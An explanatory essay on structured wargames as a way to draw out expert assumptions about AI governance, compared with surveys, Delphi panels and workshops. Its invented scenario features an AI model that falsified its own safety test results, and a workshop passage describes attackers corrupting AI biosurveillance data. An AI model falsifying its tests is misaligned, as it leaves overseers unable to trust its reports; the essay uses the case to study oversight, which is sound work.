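# Structured wargames as a way of eliciting expert assumptions about AI futures

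## What a structured wargame is and what it can draw out of experts

A wargame is an exercise in which people play roles and make decisions that affect the situations they face next. Armed forces developed the method to study battles and campaigns, but a wargame (or simply a game) does not have to be about war. RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, lists urban planning, climate change, drug policy and disaster response among the subjects that RAND and others have explored this way. Since 2017, researchers have also run games about advanced AI.

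Much of what specialists believe about how companies will deploy AI and how governments will govern it never appears in papers or interviews, often because it seems too obvious to mention. An official may assume that a company will obey an order, and an engineer may assume that somebody can always switch a system off. Elicitation means drawing out people's judgements through a planned procedure that leaves a record. A structured wargame can do this because it has fixed roles, set turns and a written account of what each team decided and why. Players who must act on their beliefs and deal with the results tend to reveal some that they would not have thought to list.

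Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, defines a wargame as having human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) adopts an older definition by the game designer Peter Perla, in which no real forces take part and the sequence of events both affects the players' decisions and depends on them. Both definitions exclude computer simulations that run without people. Perla's also excludes seminars about a situation that stays the same whatever the participants say.

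### One move, from briefing to debrief

In an invented example, three teams of players represent a national government, that country's leading AI company and a rival company abroad. Each team makes its decisions jointly. A separate control team runs the game, supplies information, plays any party that has no team and decides the results of the teams' actions.

The control team opens with a briefing. The leading company has discovered that its newest model, already at work in hospitals and banks, falsified some of its own safety test results. The government and the company receive the full report, while the rival hears only a rumour. Each group then has forty minutes to decide what to do and write down its reasons. The government group orders the company to withdraw the model for 90 days, repeat the tests and report back, giving as its reason that the public will not accept a model that cheated.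 The rival decides to offer hospitals a cheap replacement. Neither group knows what the other has chosen. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, an AI game in which all teams likewise commit to their actions before any of them learns the others'.

The next step is adjudication, in which the control team decides what follows from the players' choices, using judgement, rules, dice or a model. Here it rules that the company complies, the same staff repeat the same tests, and the model passes. It also rules that most hospitals have switched to the rival's product, which nobody in the country has examined. The control team announces both results to the government group. This announcement is an inject, the term for any new information the control team gives players during play, and it creates the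 situation for the next turn. Each turn, from situation to decision and reasons, is called a move. After the last move, the players step out of their roles and explain their thinking in a debrief. A run is one playthrough of the whole game by one set of players.

The government group's order to repeat the tests made sense only if the tests could show whether the model was now safe, and the model had already falsified those same tests. Nobody in the group had said that they were relying on the tests in this way. The group also counted on the hospitals to wait. Both are assumptions, meaning propositions on which a player's decision depends, whether or not the player has stated them. To check for an assumption, the control team can ask in the debrief whether the group would have decided differently had it believed the opposite, or it can change the situation in the next move and watch whether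 the group's decision changes.

The inference can be wrong, because the group may have distrusted the tests all along and chosen 90 days to calm the press, or it may have run out of its forty minutes. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, adds that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in life, because no real lives are at stake and the game stops after the last move. A drastic order near the end of a game may therefore be a response to the game ending rather than a sign of any belief about AI. A decision alone suggests an assumption, which the players' recorded reasons and debrief answers can support or contradict.

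Games vary greatly in size. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place the decision game at the small end. It consists of an hour or two of prompts and questions, and the players' choices often have no effect on what happens next. A tabletop exercise is a mid-sized, discussion-based game that usually lasts a few hours and often has only one side. Full-scale games, at the large end, last several days and take months or even a year to prepare.

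### Assumptions, forecasts, preferences and plans

A record of the government group's forty minutes would contain several kinds of statement that are easy to confuse. "The company will have a fix by spring" is a forecast, which an analyst can later score against events. "Better a month without the model than one more falsified test" is a preference between outcomes. The order, with its deadline and its report, is a plan. The trustworthiness of the tests is an assumption, and all three may depend on it.

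The plan alone does not show what the players believe. Suppose the withdrawal causes a loss *C*, the harm it might avert would cause a loss *L*, and *p* is the probability that the withdrawal averts that harm. On this simple accounting, the group should give the order when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the players think the harm is a hundred times worse than the withdrawal, any chance of success above 1% justifies the order, but if they think it is only twice as bad, they need a chance above 50%. A group with little faith in the tests and great fear of the harm can therefore give the same order as a group with strong faith and moderate fear. A game meant to elicit beliefs needs a record of the players' arguments as well as their choice, because only their reasons distinguish the two groups.

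Roles also make moves harder to interpret. When a civil servant plays the foreign company and undercuts its competitor, the move shows how the civil servant thinks such a company behaves. This assumption about another actor is often more useful to know than the civil servant's own preferences, which the move doesn't reveal.

### Games for exploring, and games for other purposes

Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer and policy researcher at RAND, divides games that inform policy into four types. The table is based on the summary by Gruetzemacher and colleagues and applies each type to the invented case.

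| Type of game | What it is for | In the case of the falsified tests |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Eliciting experts' mental models of a problem and of how it may evolve | What do officials and engineers think happens after such a discovery, and why? |
| Alternative conditions | Comparing decisions made in different circumstances | Do groups decide differently when an outside laboratory does the testing? |
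| Innovation | Finding options that break with the status quo | What could a government do besides withdrawing the model? |
| Evaluation | Judging players' actions against a standard | Did the group follow the existing emergency procedure? |

A mental model is a person's working picture of the parts of a problem and how they affect one another. Assumptions are pieces of that picture, so eliciting them falls under system exploration. In the other types of game, the designer has to settle much of the picture beforehand. A designer who compares two testing arrangements has already concluded that testing is what matters, and one who grades players against a procedure has already accepted the procedure. In system exploration, the designer leaves such questions open, and the players may turn out to care far more about the hospitals than about the tests.

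The types of game can be run in sequence. If an exploratory game suggests that officials rely heavily on a company's own tests, a later alternative-conditions game can vary who does the testing to see whether the officials' decisions change. This order fits Bartels's advice to sponsors in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* that broad questions tend to generate areas for later analysis, while focused questions tend to generate more specific hypotheses.

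All four types involve collecting data. Many other games are meant to teach their players. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, separates games for entertainment, training and research, while Lawfare distinguishes teaching, exploration and analysis. The same materials can serve more than one purpose. Intelligence Rising is primarily a teaching game, but its facilitators have also drawn research findings from it.

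For elicitation, the difference matters most in the control team's rulings. Rubel describes games in which the control team decides that certain conditions must occur, then invents events that could have produced them. He finds this most often in educational games, where it does no harm if the players learn what they came for. But suppose the control team in the invented game wanted to teach that self-testing fails, and arranged a disaster to prove it. After that, the government group's distrust of company tests would partly reflect the control team's opinion.

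### From the Naval War College to the AI companies

William McCarty Little, a retired naval officer, started two-sided gaming at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. According to a Hoover Institution essay on the college's games, he was using wargames modeled on the Prussian army's *Kriegsspiel* in his lectures as early as 1886. Brightman and Dewey's *Trends in Modern War Gaming* recounts that he joined the faculty in 1887 and developed games with a thinking opponent on each side. It quotes the college, which attributed the power of such games to "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". If an officer assumed that the enemy would stay in port, the colleague playing the enemy could now test that assumption by sailing.

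Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College wargamed many campaigns against Japan. In a lecture there in 1960, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that so many people had played the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". The remark is weak evidence that wargames predict, though people have quoted it as such ever since. Sea History (2020) notes that Nimitz made an exception for the kamikaze attacks and that he was playing to his audience. A set of discussion questions from the Hoover Institution lists Japanese skill in night fighting as something else the games largely failed to anticipate.

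Even taken at face value, Nimitz's remark is about the range of events the games covered. Officers who have seen a campaign unfold in a hundred ways will find few events strange, but they could not have learned from any single run which version to expect. Brightman and Dewey think listeners misconstrued Nimitz from the start, and they place the value of the games in the players' deliberations rather than in any quantitative result. The Hoover essay on the games stresses their use in teaching. The Navy's staff often dismissed the games, which gained their influence through the students, who were free to question the rules and who went on to lead the war.

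In the mid-1950s, Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and other social scientists at RAND adapted wargames from simulating fleets to simulating governments. Specialists on a country played the roles of its leaders in an international crisis, and referees introduced events that no government controlled. By the 1960s, analysts were using games to study nuclear catastrophe.

Wargames about AI came much later. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge tried out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy, which grew into Intelligence Rising. RAND has since run its own series, the Day After Artificial General Intelligence exercises. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on them.

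AI companies have taken up something similar. In October 2026 Axios reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately gaming out the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI event; Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints the story. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Axios mentions no opposing teams or rulings, so some of these sessions may be closer to planning discussions than to wargames. Still, the story contains many assumptions that a game could test. The planners thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack, and they expected Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, to move fast to shut AI down. They also supposed that politicians in a crisis would turn to policies that the companies had helped to shape beforehand.

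### What kind of knowledge a game produces

In his article, Rubel asks what kind of knowledge comes out of a game and how anyone can tell whether it is sound, which game sponsors seldom press. He starts from John Hanley's scale, which orders problems by how much about them is unknown. At one end, every element is known and an engineer can calculate the answer. Further along, chance enters, and then opponents whose free choices decide the result. At the far end, people understand so little about the problem, including the beliefs and values of those who will decide, that they cannot state it in any of those terms. Hanley calls this structural indeterminacy, and Rubel thinks gaming is worthwhile for problems of this kind. How a government would respond to an AI model that had falsified its tests is surely one of them.

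A loosely structured problem yields loosely structured knowledge. Rubel calls this knowledge "indicative", meaning that a game can at best point to possibilities and to links of cause and effect that may hold, and anyone who applies them must use judgement. Some findings are firmer. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency that had expected federal help to arrive automatically learned that the law required a formal request. A game about AI might similarly reveal that two ministries each believe the other holds the power to order a withdrawal, and a lawyer could then check which of them, if either, does.

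Other findings deserve much less trust than they get. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, a small group within the control team played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, it made quick, aggressive decisions, which allowed the commanders below it to strike first and win a crushing victory. The conclusion afterwards was that fast, networked command had proved its worth. Rubel rejects that conclusion because the leadership behaved too unrealistically for the victory to show anything about command. The result depended on the organisers' own assumption that national leaders would act quickly and aggressively.

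Rubel also insists that a game is more than conversation. If the only data from an event are what participants said, he calls it a BOGSAT, short for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Brightman and Dewey seem to say the reverse, that the true power of gaming lies in the dialogue within each player group. Both have a point when the aim is to elicit assumptions. Players give their reasons in the dialogue, which is worth more than ordinary talk because they must reach a decision, an opponent will answer it, and they will face the result.

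Brightman and Dewey quote Kenneth Watman, a former director of the college's gaming department, who wrote in 2003 that games are a powerful way to develop questions, issues and provisional insights, which analysts must then examine more rigorously by other methods. Bartels similarly recommends in War on the Rocks that games be used together with modelling and exercises. In the invented case, a technical team could check whether outside testers would have caught the falsified results, and a survey of hospitals could show how many would really change supplier within 90 days.

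## Choosing between a game, a survey and a scenario workshop

A wargame is an expensive way to find out what people think, and organisers usually have cheaper options. In a survey, many people answer the same written questions separately. In a scenario workshop, people develop or discuss possible futures together, but nobody makes opposing moves or rules on what follows from a decision. The Delphi method lies between these two. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

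### One question in three forms

Suppose a national government uses a system of AI agents in a dozen departments. The agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as answering letters, approving payments and updating case files. One day the system stops disability payments to 60,000 people, and nobody can explain why. Officials want to know who has the authority to halt it.

Officials could send a survey to 400 civil servants, lawyers and engineers. Respondents would choose from five bodies in answer to "Who should have the authority to halt an AI agent system used across government after a serious incident?" They would also estimate the probability that somebody halts the system within 24 hours. The results might be 60% for the national AI regulator and a median probability of 70%. Officials would learn how common each view is, overall and by profession, but not whether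 the people who chose the regulator had noticed that its staff have no access to the system, unless the survey included a question about this.

In a workshop, mixed tables of lawyers, engineers and officials would hear about the same incident and spend a morning working out a procedure for halting the system. A lawyer might point out that the regulator's powers cover companies but not ministries. An engineer might add that a complete stop would freeze two million other people's payments. Officials would leave with a list of options and obstacles, and probably a procedure that everyone at the table could accept, but nobody would have to give the order to halt the system or refuse to carry it out.

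The third form is a one-day game with 24 players in four groups: the prime minister's office, the departments that use the system, the company that supplies it, and the regulator. In the first move, the regulator group orders a halt. The company group refuses to act until its customer confirms the order. The departments group leaves the payments software running because it has no clerks to replace it, and the prime minister's group, which has spoken to none of the others, announces that the system is off. Officials now have one chain of decisions and each group's written reasons, which may show that the regulator group thought an order would be enough and that the prime minister's group believed a system like this has an off switch. A single run cannot show how many real officials share these beliefs.

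| | Survey | Delphi | Scenario workshop | Wargame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it elicits | Forecasts, preferences, short written reasons | The same, revised in the light of other people's reasons | Options, obstacles, a shared picture of the problem | Decisions, the arguments behind them, beliefs about how other actors behave |
| Usual number of people | Hundreds or thousands | Dozens or hundreds | About ten to several dozen | About ten to several dozen in each run |
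| Independence of answers | High | High in the first round, lower afterwards | Low, because tables talk | Low, because groups decide jointly and react to one another |
| Interaction | None | Written and anonymous | Discussion, mostly cooperative | Discussion within groups, opposition between them |
| Cost | A few minutes to an hour from each person | Several sessions from each person, and staff to summarise each round | Up to a day from each person, plus moderators | A day or more from each person, plus a control team and long preparation |
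| Repeatability | High, since the same words can go out again | Fair | Low | Low, unless the designers fix the scenario and the rules |

### What researchers have learned by surveying AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate they are, has surveyed a standing panel about AI every month since the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as finding out what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public. The topics change from month to month. The tenth wave, described in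 *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about possible benefits such as longer lives.

A standing survey panel lets researchers ask the same people the same question twice. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports how a panel rated the importance of AI by 2040, first in its opening wave and again in April and May 2026. The ten-level scale put credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Games could not measure so small a shift, because a second run has different events and usually different players.

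In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. The date depends on a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

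An older survey shows how much a definition can change a forecast date. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions and what that wording brought to mind for respondents.

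Players in a game can ask what a phrase means, and they will often discover that they disagree about it. This is only a modest advantage over a questionnaire, because the scenario's writer also chooses words that frame the problem for everyone in the room. A survey team can test the effect of wording by giving each half of a randomly split sample a different version and measuring how the answers differ.

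Surveys can also borrow from games by asking conditional questions. Swedroe's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes a survey of about 560 people, run between October 2025 and February 2026, that defined slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked about the economy in each case. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* breaks down the sample as 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters, 27 specialists from the AI industry and 25 experts on AI policy. Only 121 were specialists in economics or AI. By Klement's account, even in the rapid case only the industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year. Respondents have to accept a situation and reason from it, as players do, but their answers don't change the situation and no other respondent acts against them.

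An advantage of forecasts is that people can check them later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. An organiser who uses an expert survey to choose a game's starting point should allow for that error, because the dates and capabilities that the panel considers moderate may already be out of date when the game begins.

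### Delphi: feedback without a meeting

Researchers at RAND devised the Delphi method in the 1950s. MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative published the results of a large Delphi study on AI in June 2026. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk over three anonymous rounds in late 2025, and saw their peers' reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Their answers varied widely when they were asked for their three greatest concerns, and even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%.

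Experts on the LEAP panel gave very different estimates, using a much narrower definition of catastrophe. They put the probability that AI causes a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). LEAP counted only events that kill more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. For the Delphi panel, a million deaths was enough, as were losses above 100 billion US dollars or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single very bad cyberattack could therefore meet the Delphi threshold without coming close to LEAP's. The panels and procedures also differed, but the definitions probably explain most of the gap.

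The anonymity matters when some participants outrank others. In the invented case, a junior lawyer could write in the first round that the regulator has no power over ministries, and a permanent secretary could change an answer in the second without having to concede the point in public. But later answers are no longer independent. When opinions converge, some people may have learned something while others just moved towards the average, so an analyst should keep the first-round answers and examine the reasons people gave for changing them. A Delphi panel also doesn't play out what happens when the regulator acts on the majority's view and a ministry ignores it.

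### A workshop with attackers but no opponent

*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent workshop that came close to being a game. Violet teaming combines red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) with blue teaming (working on its defences), and extends both to the institutions around the technology. The organisers, mostly from Georgetown University and Texas A&M University, applied it to AI for biosurveillance, which means monitoring people and the environment for any dangerous organism, including those not on any list.

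The organizers divided the experts into groups of four or five and tried to include in each group people who knew the application, the technology, policy or implementation, and security. Each group followed one hypothetical AI capability through three sessions, with about an hour of discussion in each. In the first session, its members played advisers to the US Department of Defense and proposed the most useful capability. In the second, they played well-resourced attackers deciding whether that capability would help them do harm with a biological agent. In the third, they played government officials who had to put the capability into use while dealing with the weaknesses they had just found.

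In the second session, the groups concluded that the capabilities they were discussing would make an attacker's plan slower and more complicated than simpler alternatives. They thought an attacker was more likely to corrupt the data or break into the system, producing a "smokescreen" of false alarms that would hide a real attack or destroy trust in the monitoring. Much of the public debate is instead about AI that helps people design more dangerous pathogens. In the third session, one group suggested telephoning the laboratory as a defence against faked results. Elsewhere, policy experts pointed out that a promising proposal needed legal powers the agency in the scenario did not have, and the group rewrote it.

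All of this is useful, and the last example closely resembles what a game about halting an AI system might uncover. But the same people came up with the idea, attacked it in the second session and defended it in the third. After someone proposed the telephone call, nobody had a turn to defeat it. In a wargame, an opposing group could have drawn on the workshop's other finding and raised so many false alarms that no one could telephone about them all. The workshop also had no control team to rule on whether the call would have worked, so the group never had to deal with its failure.

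The lack of opposition also had advantages. Batalis and colleagues observed that participants discussed misuse more candidly because they knew from the start that they could repair the problems in a later session. Players trying to beat another group have a reason to hide their weaknesses. The organisers also left some details of the attack open. The groups spent time deciding what to focus on as a result, but this openness led to the most novel ideas of the day. These are the organisers' impressions of a single pilot with no comparison groups using another format, and they do not present them as a systematic evaluation.

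### Does interaction add information?

Asking an expert whether a ministry would obey a regulator means asking for a forecast of what other people will decide in a conflict, and experts are poor at such forecasts. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 expert and 169 novice forecasts of decisions in eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing.

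Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, have argued for many years that role-play does better. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with an example from New Zealand, where the government was breaking up its electricity monopoly. Executives at Contact Energy, one of the new companies, played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. The results clashed so badly with the executives' beliefs about the market that they ignored them. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

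Green tested the idea on six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and an appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets. Everyone received the same description and list of possible decisions. Some participants, mostly students, picked the decision they thought most likely. Twenty-one game theorists did the same by email. Other participants, also mostly students, each took a role, met the other side and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time. The unaided forecasts were right 28% of the time, the game theorists' 37% and the role-players' 64%. Choosing at random would have been right 27% of the time.

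In one of the six cases, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a drug, and the consumers who might suffer from the decision were not in the room. Game theorists beat role-players on this case by 84% to 76%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, excluded it because the opposing parties did not interact, which left the game theorists at 28% and the role-players at 61% on the other five. The exclusion favors Armstrong's side of the argument, but it is reasonable, and the excluded case supports the explanation that role-play helps because people with conflicting interests meet.

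Critics had suggested that game theorists might do better with other kinds of conflict. In response, Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts similar to ones game theorists had tried to predict, including a takeover battle and a dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. The game theorists did better on these three, but across all eight conflicts they only matched the students using unaided judgement.

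These comparisons don't show whether the meeting itself helps or only the effort of seeing the other side's point of view. *Role Thinking* tests this by asking people to consider how each party would see the conflict, without acting it out. Naval postgraduate students, who served as the experts, and second-year university students both scored close to chance. Groups that acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time.

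| Method | Forecasters | Conflicts | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 8 | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | Students | 8 | 31% |
| Game theorists' judgement | Game theorists | 8 | 31% |
| Thinking about the roles alone | Naval postgraduates | 9 | 31% |
| Thinking about the roles alone | Students | 9 | 33% |
| Role-play with interaction | Students | 8 | 62% |

This result matters for workshops too. Participants on the attacking side of the violet teaming pilot worked in groups, but they were still imagining an adversary, much like the people who only thought about roles. Their view that a given tool would not help to design a pathogen is a technical judgement and may well be right, but there is less support for their view of what real attackers would choose instead.

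Forecasts can also improve without interaction. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters using structured analogies, a method in which they list similar past conflicts and predict from how those ended, were right 45% of the time. A typical role-play needed about six people to produce one forecast, but the number of people does not explain its advantage. When Green took the game theorists' most common forecast for each conflict, it was right in three cases out of eight, while the most common role-play result was right in seven.

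The conflicts had all ended by the time most participants read about them, and some might have remembered the outcomes. Green disguised the names and, in the later study, discarded answers from anyone who identified the case, so memory cannot account for much of role-play's advantage. The people who wrote the descriptions often knew the outcome and may have picked details that pointed towards it, but the unaided judges and the game theorists read the same details and gained little from them. For two of the conflicts, the nurses' dispute and a pay dispute in American football, the lists of options were written before the dispute ended, and role-play did better in both.

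The fixed lists are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the results to AI. Participants chose from a handful of options, one of which roughly matched what had happened. Even so, for three of the eight conflicts, most of the raters Green recruited found no option that fully matched the real outcome. There would be no such list after an incident with a government AI system, and the 62% hit rate doesn't measure how often an open-ended game would find the right answer. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of the debate, reports a related criticism by Bolton, who argued that designing a role-play requires knowledge of game theory. If so, some of the accuracy is due to the person who chose which parties to include.

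*Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) advises choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent, yet most of Green's players were students he recruited for convenience. Their success suggests that the advice is less important than it sounds. In the nurses' dispute, Green also tried two groups of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. Neither group had reached a settlement after an hour and a half, though both correctly named the real one when he asked how the talks would have ended. Two groups are too few to support a conclusion, and nearly all of the evidence on role-play here comes from two researchers who favour the method. *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green, 2002) answers the first round of critics and still concludes that role-play is preferable, but a large independent replication would be more convincing.

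The experiments are good evidence that opposing groups produce information which the same people would not have supplied on a questionnaire. But they measure the outcome of a dispute, which is quite different from an expert's assumptions. A student who plays a nurse has no special beliefs about nursing. The groups got the settlement right because their roles had conflicting interests. A game about halting an AI system could likewise end realistically while the organisers learn little about what any player believed, unless they also record the arguments.

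### When a game and a survey disagree

Green compared methods with what had really happened. Many questions about AI have no real outcomes to compare with yet, and the same is true of nuclear war. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used both a wargame and a survey experiment to study whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as those with a low explosive yield, make leaders more likely to use nuclear weapons at all.

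The wargame, SIGNAL, is an online game in which three players run imaginary countries and compete for points over five rounds. Two of the players have nuclear weapons. Software applies the rules, so no control team has to judge anything. In 209 games the nuclear players had only high-yield weapons, and in 216 they had tailored weapons as well. In the survey, 208 people advised a fictional leader through a crisis that began with a foreign military base and went on to a cyberattack and a nuclear threat. They too had either high-yield weapons alone or both kinds.

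Reddie and Goldblum analysed both sets of data with logistic regression, which models the odds of nuclear use. If *p* is the probability of use, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*,

where *x* is 1 when tailored weapons are available and 0 when they are not. Having them multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*₁. In the survey, *b*₀ was −0.722 and *b*₁ was 1.316, so the share of people who recommended nuclear use went from about 33% to about 64%, and the odds more than tripled. In the game, *b*₀ was 0.981 and *b*₁ was 0.021. Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games whether or not they had the tailored kind.

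A statistically insignificant result does not prove there is no effect. With a standard error of 0.218, the game data are consistent with anything from a fall of a third in the odds to a rise of a little over a half, but not with a tripling, so the two methods did give different answers.

Part of the reason may be that the survey's respondents faced no consequences for their advice. They could recommend as many options as they liked, and when Reddie and Goldblum counted only those who ranked a nuclear option first, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Players in SIGNAL, by contrast, had to spend resources to prepare an attack, and their opponents could retaliate. A survey respondent who ticks "halt the system immediately" likewise does not have to deal with two million frozen payments.

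These results do not show that the game was right. Players used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of games, which suggests that they were playing for points on a map, and a rate that high leaves less room for new weapons to raise it. Players also knew which round was the last. When the researchers excluded that round, the estimated rise in the odds of nuclear use grew from 2% to 24%, but it was still not statistically significant. The two studies also differed in their participants and the situations they presented, so interaction between players may explain only part of the gap. Running just one of the studies would not have revealed that the answer depended on the method.

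### Rules for choosing, and using methods in sequence

Some questions need none of these methods. For example, whether the regulator has the legal power to halt a ministry's software is a question for a lawyer, and 24 senior people should not spend a day guessing the answer.

A survey is the right choice when the sponsor wants to know how common a belief is, how it differs between professions or whether it is changing. The survey team should try out at least two wordings. If the sponsor wants only a probability, human experts may no longer be the best source. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the top humans on standard questions, while a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. It lists conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened first, among the remaining challenges. An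 AI forecaster also cannot reveal what a particular group of officials takes for granted.

A Delphi survey suits a question on which experts have reasons worth exchanging but would defer to one another in a meeting. A workshop is better when nobody yet knows what the options are, or when each profession knows part of the answer that the others don't. A game is worth the effort when the answer depends on how somebody else will respond, such as whether the company complies or whether the prime minister's office backs the regulator once payments stop. The evidence for role-play is much weaker when no other party can react, as with the drug company's board.

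Most of the cost is people's time. Green estimated that writing up a conflict takes 40 hours, and that ten role-plays with six students each take the equivalent of another ten hours of expert time, since a student's hour costs at most a sixth of an expert's. With experts in every role, the role-plays would take 60 hours of expert time. In the invented case, a seven-hour day with 24 players uses 168 hours of senior people's time and yields one run. In the same 168 hours, about 500 people could each answer a 20-minute survey. A sponsor who can fund only one run and wants a percentage should commission the survey, because one run with a small, invited group cannot produce a meaningful percentage.

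Organisers who can use more than one method should order them so that each helps them prepare the next. For the government's AI system, a short survey could come first and show where lawyers and engineers disagree about who may halt it. A workshop could then correct factual mistakes and list the options, so that players don't spend their first move in the game arguing about statutes. The game would test the remaining disagreements under pressure. Afterwards, a second survey could ask a few hundred officials about whatever came up in the game, such as the belief that an off switch exists. Organisers could also survey the players before and after the game to see whether their views changed.

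The workshop and the game should have different participants. People who have spent a morning agreeing on a procedure for halting the system will have it in mind when the game starts, and their first decision will reflect what they learned in the workshop. If the same people have to do both, the game should come first.

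## Choosing the players and mixing the groups

Players can only reveal assumptions they hold, so the choice of players limits a game's findings. The organiser first identifies the kinds of knowledge the question requires, before deciding whom to invite, how many people to include, and where each person will sit and play.

### From the question to the guest list

Downes-Martin (2012), in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, recommends interviewing the sponsor for about an hour. The organiser asks what the sponsor wants, keeps asking why each answer matters, and then writes the answers in full sentences. The nouns show which actors the game must represent, and the verbs show what those actors must be able to do.

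In the invented game about halting the government's AI agents, the sponsor might say, "If the regulator orders the company to halt a system that a dozen departments depend on, the prime minister will have to defend the result." That sentence names the four groups of players. Its verbs indicate what the players need to know between them: what the law lets a regulator order, how engineers halt the agents, how departments would manage without them, and what a prime minister can defend in public.

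Batalis and colleagues wanted four kinds of expertise in each group of the violet teaming pilot, and organizers can use these as a checklist to find gaps. In the halting game, the expertise would come from benefits managers, engineers, officials and lawyers, and security specialists. The easiest person to forget is probably the manager of a local benefits office, who knows whether clerks could still make payments by hand.

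Group size depends on how many kinds of knowledge each group needs and how long each person needs to speak. *Battle for Value* (May and Smith, 2012) puts five or six people in each team of a business wargame. In a forty-minute move, six people have less than seven minutes each, while two would have twenty. Each person in a pair can say more, but pairs bring fewer kinds of knowledge and suffer badly if someone doesn't turn up. Six is about the upper limit for a group whose members must all explain themselves, so the halting game has four groups of six.

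### What senior players add and what they cost

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, explain how political scientists can use games. One advantage they propose, according to a review by Tecott (2022), *Article Review 157*, is that elite players resemble real decision-makers more closely than the usual survey samples do. *How to make elite experiments work in International Relations* also cites research in which experiments on other people did not consistently predict what elites decided. Green's student role-players were good at predicting how disputes would end, but students cannot show what a permanent secretary takes for granted. Senior officials also know how authority works in practice, such as whether a regulator would ever give a ministry an order without first calling the prime minister's office.

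Getting senior officials to attend is difficult. ARI's *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn't Ready* describes a typical Pentagon game in which the organisers invite four-star generals and undersecretaries but get a room full of substitutes. A substitute may know the subject better than the person who sent them, but has to guess what that person would decide. The substitute's moves therefore partly reflect assumptions about the boss, and an analyst should read them that way.

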